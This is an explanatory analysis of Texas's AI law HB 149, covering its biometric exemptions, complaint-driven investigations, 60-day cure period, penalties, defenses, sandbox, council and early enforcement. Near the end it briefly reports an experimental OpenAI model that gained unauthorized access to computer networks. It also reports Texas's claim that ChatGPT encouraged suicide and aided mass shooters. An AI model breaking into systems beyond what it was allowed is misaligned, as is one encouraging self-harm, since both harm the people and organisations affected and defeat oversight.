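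HB 149 also amends the state's biometric privacy law, which generally requires companies to get consent before capturing fingerprints, voiceprints or face data for commercial use. In addition to the Senate's exception for photos that people made public themselves, it exempts companies that use biometric data to train AI, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. If a company later uses the training data for another commercial purpose, the privacy law's penalties and rules on destroying data can apply.

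The Senate's exception for security and fraud detection is broad because it also covers AI used to prevent or investigate "any other illegal activity". A store that scanned every customer's face to catch known shoplifters could probably rely on it. For companies outside the exceptions, any violation of the biometric privacy law also violates HB 149, and the state does not have to prove that the company intended to break the law.

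### From complaint to court

Enforcement starts with a complaint. HB 149 gave the attorney general until 1 September 2026, eight months after the bans took effect, to open an online complaint form for consumers. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) points out that a single complaint allows the attorney general to issue a civil investigative demand. Nobody has to swear that the complaint is true, and the office does not need reasonable suspicion.

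They give the example of a Texan who complains that a chatbot censors users in violation of the First Amendment. The attorney general could demand documents from both the Texas company that offers the chatbot and the out-of-state firm that built its model. The complaint would probably fail in court, but both firms would still have to respond to the demand.

The attorney general can ask for a system's purpose, types of training data, inputs and outputs, performance measures, known limitations and safeguards. Much of this list repeats HB 1709's yearly impact assessment almost word for word, but under HB 149 companies need to produce the information only if the state demands it. The list omits the assessment's analysis of discrimination risk, although the attorney general can also request any other relevant documents that are reasonably necessary.

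The procedure comes from Texas antitrust law, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*. The attorney general can demand documents, sworn written answers and oral testimony. A company has at most 20 days to ask a court to change or cancel the demand, and the court presumes that the attorney general acted in good faith. Under the antitrust law, the attorney general can't demand documents from sole proprietorships and partnerships with gross income of $5 million or less. If that limit also applies to AI cases, it would help some small firms, but not small corporations.

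Shook, Hardy & Bacon thinks it is unclear whether the attorney general can issue a demand without a complaint. If one is required, a job applicant's complaint about a hiring tool might not be enough to start an investigation, because the complaint form is for consumers.

If the attorney general concludes that a company has violated HB 149, the attorney general must notify the company in writing and identify the provisions involved. The company then has 60 days, compared with 30 under HB 1709, to fix the violation, document the fix and change its policies to prevent another. A company that does so in time cannot be sued over the violation.

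Otherwise, the attorney general can sue for penalties, a court order and legal costs. If the state wins, the attorney general can recommend further action by an agency that licenses the company. The agency can suspend or revoke the license and impose a penalty of up to $100,000. Individuals cannot sue under HB 149, but they keep any rights they have under other laws.

### Penalties

A company that does not cure a violation in time faces these penalties:

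- $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, or for breaking a written statement to the attorney general about a cure;
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each uncurable violation;
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues.

If a court found two uncurable violations and added ten days of daily penalties, the minimum would be 2 × $80,000 plus 10 × $2,000, or $180,000. The maximum would be 2 × $200,000 plus 10 × $40,000, or $800,000. If both violations continued for ten days and the court penalized each separately, the range would be $200,000 to $1.2 million.

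HB 149 does not define "uncurable". A company can withdraw a system, but it cannot recall every deepfake the system has produced or change its own original intent. The attorney general could argue that intentional violations are always uncurable, but that reading would make the right to cure almost useless.

*Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 for any violation that a company fails to fix within 60 days, but the range for curable violations is $10,000 to $12,000. Capriglione told the IAPP that penalties apply per violation, and gave the example of an insurer whose AI wrongly denied coverage to 5,000 homeowners. The insurer would owe $400 million to $1 billion at the IAPP's figures, but $50 million to $60 million if the violations were curable.

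An insurer would probably owe nothing for an AI system's wrongful denials. Insurers are generally exempt from the discrimination ban, and a wrongful denial that nobody intended would not violate the ban anyway. Even where a ban applies, a court might count one unlawful system as one violation, however many people it affected, because the bans cover developing or deploying a system.

### Defenses

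A company is not liable if another person uses its system in a banned way. For example, the developer of a general-purpose model is not liable if a customer uses it to discriminate.

A company also has a defense if it discovers its own violation in one of these ways:

- feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred;
- testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave;
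- following a state agency's guidelines;
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's generative AI profile or another recognized risk framework.

The statute requires a company to discover the violation as well as comply with a framework, although Ferraro and Saber describe compliance as a defense in itself. The defense is otherwise generous. It does not require the company to stop the violation after discovering it, and "feedback," read literally, could include the attorney general's own notice, though a court would probably reject that reading. The defense is most useful to a company whose employee built something unlawful without its knowledge, since a company that planned the violation has nothing to discover.

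HB 149 also presumes that companies used reasonable care. Morgan Lewis' *Texas Joins the Emerging Landscape of State Level AI Governance* (2025) takes this to mean that the attorney general must first prove a violation, which the state would have to do anyway. The attorney general cannot collect a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. The office could still ask a court to block the system, although Inside Privacy says the rule prohibits any enforcement action over such a system.

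### Where HB 149 reaches further than HB 1709

HB 149 has no small-business exemption, so a two-person start-up must obey the same bans as Google. It also defines AI more broadly than Capriglione's *H.B. No. 1709*, which covered machine learning and related technologies that use data to train statistical models. HB 149 covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, a definition that DLA Piper traces to the EU's AI Act. Software that draws its outputs from expert-written rules, without training on data, could fall under HB 149 but probably not HB 1709.

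Investigations are also easier to start under HB 149, which requires only a complaint. HB 1709 would have required reasonable cause to believe that a company had violated the law. HB 149 preempts all local rules on the use of AI, while HB 1709 would have preempted only those on high-risk systems. A Texas city therefore cannot fill gaps in the state law with its own rules on tenant screening or hiring software.

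### The sandbox, the council and the cost

The regulatory sandbox lets approved companies test AI for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause, without certain state licenses or registrations. The Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, runs it. Applicants must describe the system, assess its benefits and likely effects on the public, and plan for any harm. Companies in the program must report quarterly on performance, risks and feedback.

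The state cannot waive HB 149's own bans and disclosure rules for companies in the sandbox, which is why Ferraro and Saber call the program a "shallow safe harbor". Since HB 149 requires little else of private companies, the sandbox mainly offers relief from other state laws. It could help a company whose AI does work that normally requires a license, but it would not protect the company from federal law or from private lawsuits under other Texas laws.

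The new Texas Artificial Intelligence Council has seven members. The governor appoints three, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two each. The council can study AI, advise lawmakers and train officials, but it cannot issue binding rules or guidance. The council proposed in HB 1709 could have adopted standards for ethical AI development. HB 149 requires the new council to evaluate regulatory capture, including "undue influence by technology companies" and unfair burdens on smaller innovators, and to look into AI tools designed to censor users or competitors.

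McGinty expected HB 149 to cost $24.9 million over two years, including twelve new employees for the attorney general and eight for the Department of Information Resources. The attorney general's office would also need $4 million a year for expert witnesses and consultants, and a one-time $4.1 million for technology, including the complaint system. The department expected to spend $3 million a year on technology and related services for the sandbox.

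HB 149 did not provide any of this money. It also requires state agencies to carry out its provisions only if lawmakers specifically appropriate money for that purpose, although agencies may use other available money. This clause could excuse the attorney general from building the complaint form. Without the form, it is unclear whether the office could issue demands.

### The tenant-screening score under HB 149

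Under HB 149, the apartment company from the earlier example can keep using its score, even though the score rejects one racial group at twice the rate of everyone else. Neither the company nor its vendor intended that gap, so neither has violated the discrimination ban. The vendor does not have to write a High-Risk Report, and the apartment company does not have to tell applicants about the score or assess its impact.

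A rejected applicant who somehow learned about the score could file a complaint, since a person looking for a home counts as a consumer. The attorney general could then ask both firms how they built, tested and monitored the score, and might discover the racial gap if either firm had measured it. But the case would go no further without evidence of intent, such as a message from the vendor recommending a variable because it would exclude applicants of one race.

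Even with that message, the vendor would have 60 days to fix the score and would pay nothing if it did so and completed the paperwork. If it missed the deadline and a court found one curable violation, it would owe $10,000 to $12,000, far less than under HB 1709, plus any daily penalties. The apartment company could defend itself by showing that it didn't know about the vendor's plan. As under HB 1709, the rejected applicants would have to sue under housing law to get compensation.

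## How did each side judge the law, and has its operation borne them out?

By early December 2026, eleven months after HB 149 took effect, there was no public report of a lawsuit or a civil investigative demand under it. Texas sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in October, but under older laws.

It is hard to tell from the lack of cases whether HB 149 is working as its supporters hoped or is not being used. The law does not require the attorney general to announce demands or violation notices, or to report to lawmakers on enforcement, so if a company cures a violation in time, the public may never hear about it.

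### Clear rules and missing remedies

Capriglione and the Texas Public Policy Foundation defended the law as clear rules that favor compliance over punishment. Their best argument is that fixing a harmful system within 60 days helps people sooner than a years-long lawsuit. The intent standard also spares companies some guesswork. A landlord whose screening tool accidentally produces a racial gap knows that the gap alone does not violate HB 149.

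But the law is clearer about what companies need not do than about what counts as a violation. It does not define "uncurable", and it leaves open whether a company that knowingly keeps a biased system intends the bias. Only courts could settle these questions, because the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council cannot issue binding guidance. The law also does not expressly require a company that cures a violation to compensate the people it harmed.

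EFF-Austin, a digital rights group, liked the law's focus on actual harms but objected that rights are weak if people cannot sue to enforce them. Supporters can answer that Texans keep whatever claims they have under other laws, so a rejected renter can still use housing law. That answer is less convincing for rights that HB 149 itself creates. A patient whose doctor never discloses the use of AI may have no older law to rely on, and the Texas Legislature's final text bars private suits based on the AI chapter.

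The problem is worse when a government body breaks the rules. Only the attorney general can sue an agency for violating HB 149's bans on social scoring and biometric identification, but that office normally represents state agencies in court, so an agency's own lawyers would have to decide to sue it.

TCAI was more positive and welcomed HB 149 as the first comprehensive AI law in a Republican-led state. Ferraro and Saber also called it comprehensive, counting it as the second such state law, after Colorado's. The law covers almost any business with users in Texas, so "comprehensive" describes its reach better than its short list of requirements.

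### Cost and the growth of government

Texas Policy Research urged lawmakers to vote no unless they amended the bill. It objected to the cost of the first two years and to the more than $10 million a year after that, and it warned that a council meant to study ethics could gradually expand its role. It wanted a full review of the council by 2030 and a vote within five years on whether to keep the enforcement provisions. It also proposed lighter rules for small firms, such as those with fewer than 25 employees or less than $10 million in revenue.

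The final act includes none of these changes. It does require the state to consider how each agency uses AI and oversees its use by others when periodically reviewing whether to keep the agency.

Texas Policy Research judged the version that the House committee approved, but its account of that version is unreliable. It wrote that the committee had dropped the sandbox entirely, then counted the sandbox among the bill's main costs.

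Texas Policy Research's complaint about paperwork is stronger than HB 149's wording suggests. The law does not require private companies to document their safeguards in advance, but Ferraro and Saber advise them to follow a recognized risk framework, record the purpose of each system and prepare answers to the attorney general's questions. A company that takes this advice will do some of the work that HB 1709 would have required. Large firms can afford that work more easily, as Texas Policy Research feared, although a small firm that skips it breaks no rule.

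By August 2026, GovTech had reported that appointments to the council were still pending, citing Sauerhoff, an official at the Department of Information Resources. Abbott did appoint eight people to a different AI body in November 2025, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board* (2025).

The empty council may also have held up the sandbox, because HB 149 requires the department to create the program "in consultation with the council". There is no public sign that any company has joined. The department must report the number of participants to the legislature every year.

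The department has made more progress on disclosure. It published a standard AI notice that Sauerhoff said satisfies both HB 149 and SB 1964. An agency that uses the notice for every system avoids the conflict between the two laws over obvious uses of AI.

HB 149 gives lawmakers a way to find out which duties agencies have skipped because lawmakers did not fund them. An agency that skips a duty for this reason must certify this in its next budget request and estimate what the duty would cost.

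### Has the state used its power to investigate?

Ferraro and Saber argued in July 2025 that HB 149 narrowed the state's power to punish companies while widening its power to investigate them. They predicted that it would subject many businesses to "regulatory review and few to actual punishment". They expected the attorney general to use the new powers readily, citing the office's 2024 data privacy initiative and its settlement that year with a health care AI company over allegedly misleading product claims.

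They have been right about punishment so far, since no company is known to have paid a penalty under the law. There is no public evidence of the many investigations they expected, but a company that receives a demand has little reason to publicize it.

The office was at least accepting complaints about AI before its 1 September deadline. By June 2026, the Texas Attorney General's web page *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint* directed people with such complaints to the office's privacy form. The page does not mention HB 149. A separate law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* (2026), also requires the office to run a web page for AI complaints, so the form might serve either law or both.

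The difference could matter in court, because HB 149 lets the attorney general issue a demand after receiving a complaint through the form that HB 149 itself requires. A company could argue that a complaint came through the wrong form, though a judge might well accept one form for both laws.

According to the complaint page, people should have the business's name and full address ready. A rejected renter would know the landlord's name but perhaps not the vendor's. Complaints are also public, which may discourage some people from filing but could help journalists find out how many Texans have complained about AI and how the state responded.

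Eleven months is also a short time for a law with this procedure. If the attorney general had waited until 1 September, received a complaint that day and sent a violation notice at once, the office could not have sued until 31 October. An investigation that gave the company time to answer a demand could easily last into 2027.

### The case against OpenAI

Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 23 October 2026. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026), a reprint of a Texas Tribune story, reports his claim that ChatGPT aided mass shooters and encouraged suicide among vulnerable people. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) lists two counts, one under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act and the other under a state law that protects children online. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI,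 Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* also describes the suit as a consumer protection case.

HB 149 bans AI that encourages self-harm, but to sue OpenAI under it, Paxton would have had to prove that the company intended that result and give it 60 days to fix the problem first. He argues instead, under the deceptive practices law, that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT as safe and reliable. He can make that claim without proving that the company intended anyone to harm themselves.

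Texas is seeking up to $10,000 for each deceptive practices violation, which is no more than HB 149's minimum penalty. It also wants the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas, and from releasing any new model there until an independent evaluator has approved the model's safeguards. Even HB 1709 would only have required companies to assess their own systems.

The suit gives some support to Hodan Omaar and other critics of HB 1709, who said that existing laws already applied to AI. Other states have taken the same approach, using consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing laws, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026). But Texas has not yet won its case, and laws against deception work best when a company makes public promises about its product, so they would do little about a tenant-screening score that applicants never hear of.

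HB 149 also does little about harm that AI causes during development. In August 2026 the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026), including Texas, wrote to OpenAI about an experimental model that had gained unauthorized access to several computer networks. HB 149 bans AI meant to incite people to commit crimes, but this model broke into the networks itself. An experimental model might also escape penalties because nobody has deployed it.

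The OpenAI suit also bears on TCJL's worry about a politically ambitious attorney general. Paxton was running for the US Senate when he filed it, and his campaign's largest donor was Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI. The Gilmer Mirror notes that Texas had taken no action over the sexual deepfakes users made with xAI's chatbot, Grok, while California had opened an investigation. OpenAI responded that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

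None of this proves favoritism. HB 149's deepfake ban probably would not have applied to Grok, because it requires that producing deepfakes be the sole intent. But if the attorney general declines a case, for whatever reason, the law lets nobody else bring it.

### Federal preemption and Colorado's delay

When Abbott signed HB 149, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of AI laws, and states that ignored it could have lost federal money. HB 149 was one of five AI bills he signed that day, according to GovTech. He wrote in his signing message, which did not praise the bill, that he was signing "because it is unclear what federal law may ultimately say", and that he would tell executive agencies to protect federal funding if Congress blocked state enforcement.

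Signing HB 149 ensured that Texas would have the law if Congress did nothing. A veto could have left the state without it for years, because the legislature's next regular session was not until 2027. But the governor's instruction to agencies had a weakness, because Texans elect their attorney general separately and the governor cannot simply order that office to stop enforcing the law.

The instruction proved unnecessary because the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill nine days after Abbott signed. In a December 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome.

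That order criticized Colorado's law for its rules on algorithmic discrimination. HB 149 is a less likely target because it does not treat disparate impact alone as proof of discrimination. An executive order also cannot repeal a state law, and the Department of Information Resources continued to carry out HB 149 in 2026.

In May 2025, as Ferraro and Saber noted, Colorado Governor Jared Polis and other state leaders asked the legislature to delay the state's AI law, which was due to take effect in February 2026. Lawmakers later moved the date to 30 June 2026 and continued to argue about rewriting the law. HB 149 took effect first, although Abbott signed it 13 months after Polis signed Colorado's act.

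Colorado's delay strengthens the free-market coalition's case against HB 1709, because the bill had copied much of Colorado's law and even Colorado was not ready to impose the duties in that law. The delay is not evidence against HB 149, which had already dropped those duties.

### A new attorney general and governor

In November 2026 Texans elected new officials to administer the law. Nathan Johnson beat the Republican Mayes Middleton in the race for attorney general and will be the first Democrat to lead the office in almost 30 years (Klibanoff, *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general's office in big upset*, 2026). Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state representative, defeated Governor Greg Abbott with 56 percent of the vote (Radcliffe, *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*, 2026). Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reports that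 both winners have promised more regulation of industry and more consumer protection.

Johnson and Middleton were both state senators when the Senate passed HB 149 by a vote of 31–0, so Johnson will enforce a law he voted for.

Johnson's office alone can sue under HB 149, so he can change how the law operates without any change to its text. He could issue demands over routine complaints and publicize violation notices. He could also ask courts to rule that intentional violations cannot be cured, or that knowingly keeping a biased system shows intent, both of which are open questions under the law. Companies reassured by the law's quiet first year could face much tougher enforcement in its second.

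Only the legislature can amend the law, so Johnson cannot remove the requirement to prove intent or shorten the 60-day cure period. But he will inherit the OpenAI case, which does not depend on either provision.

The election could also decide who sits on the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council. Republicans lost the lieutenant governor's office and every other statewide race, according to *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance* (Klibanoff and Mahajan, 2026). The governor and lieutenant governor appoint five of the council's seven members, and the governor chooses its chair. If those seats are still empty when the new officials take office in January 2027, Democrats will pick most of the council. Abbott could fill his three seats before then.

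Lawmakers have already begun filing AI bills for the 2027 session. One of them, HB 914, concerns disclosing the use of AI in customer service. A disclosure rule for ordinary customer service could give consumers a protection that neither of Capriglione's bills offered.
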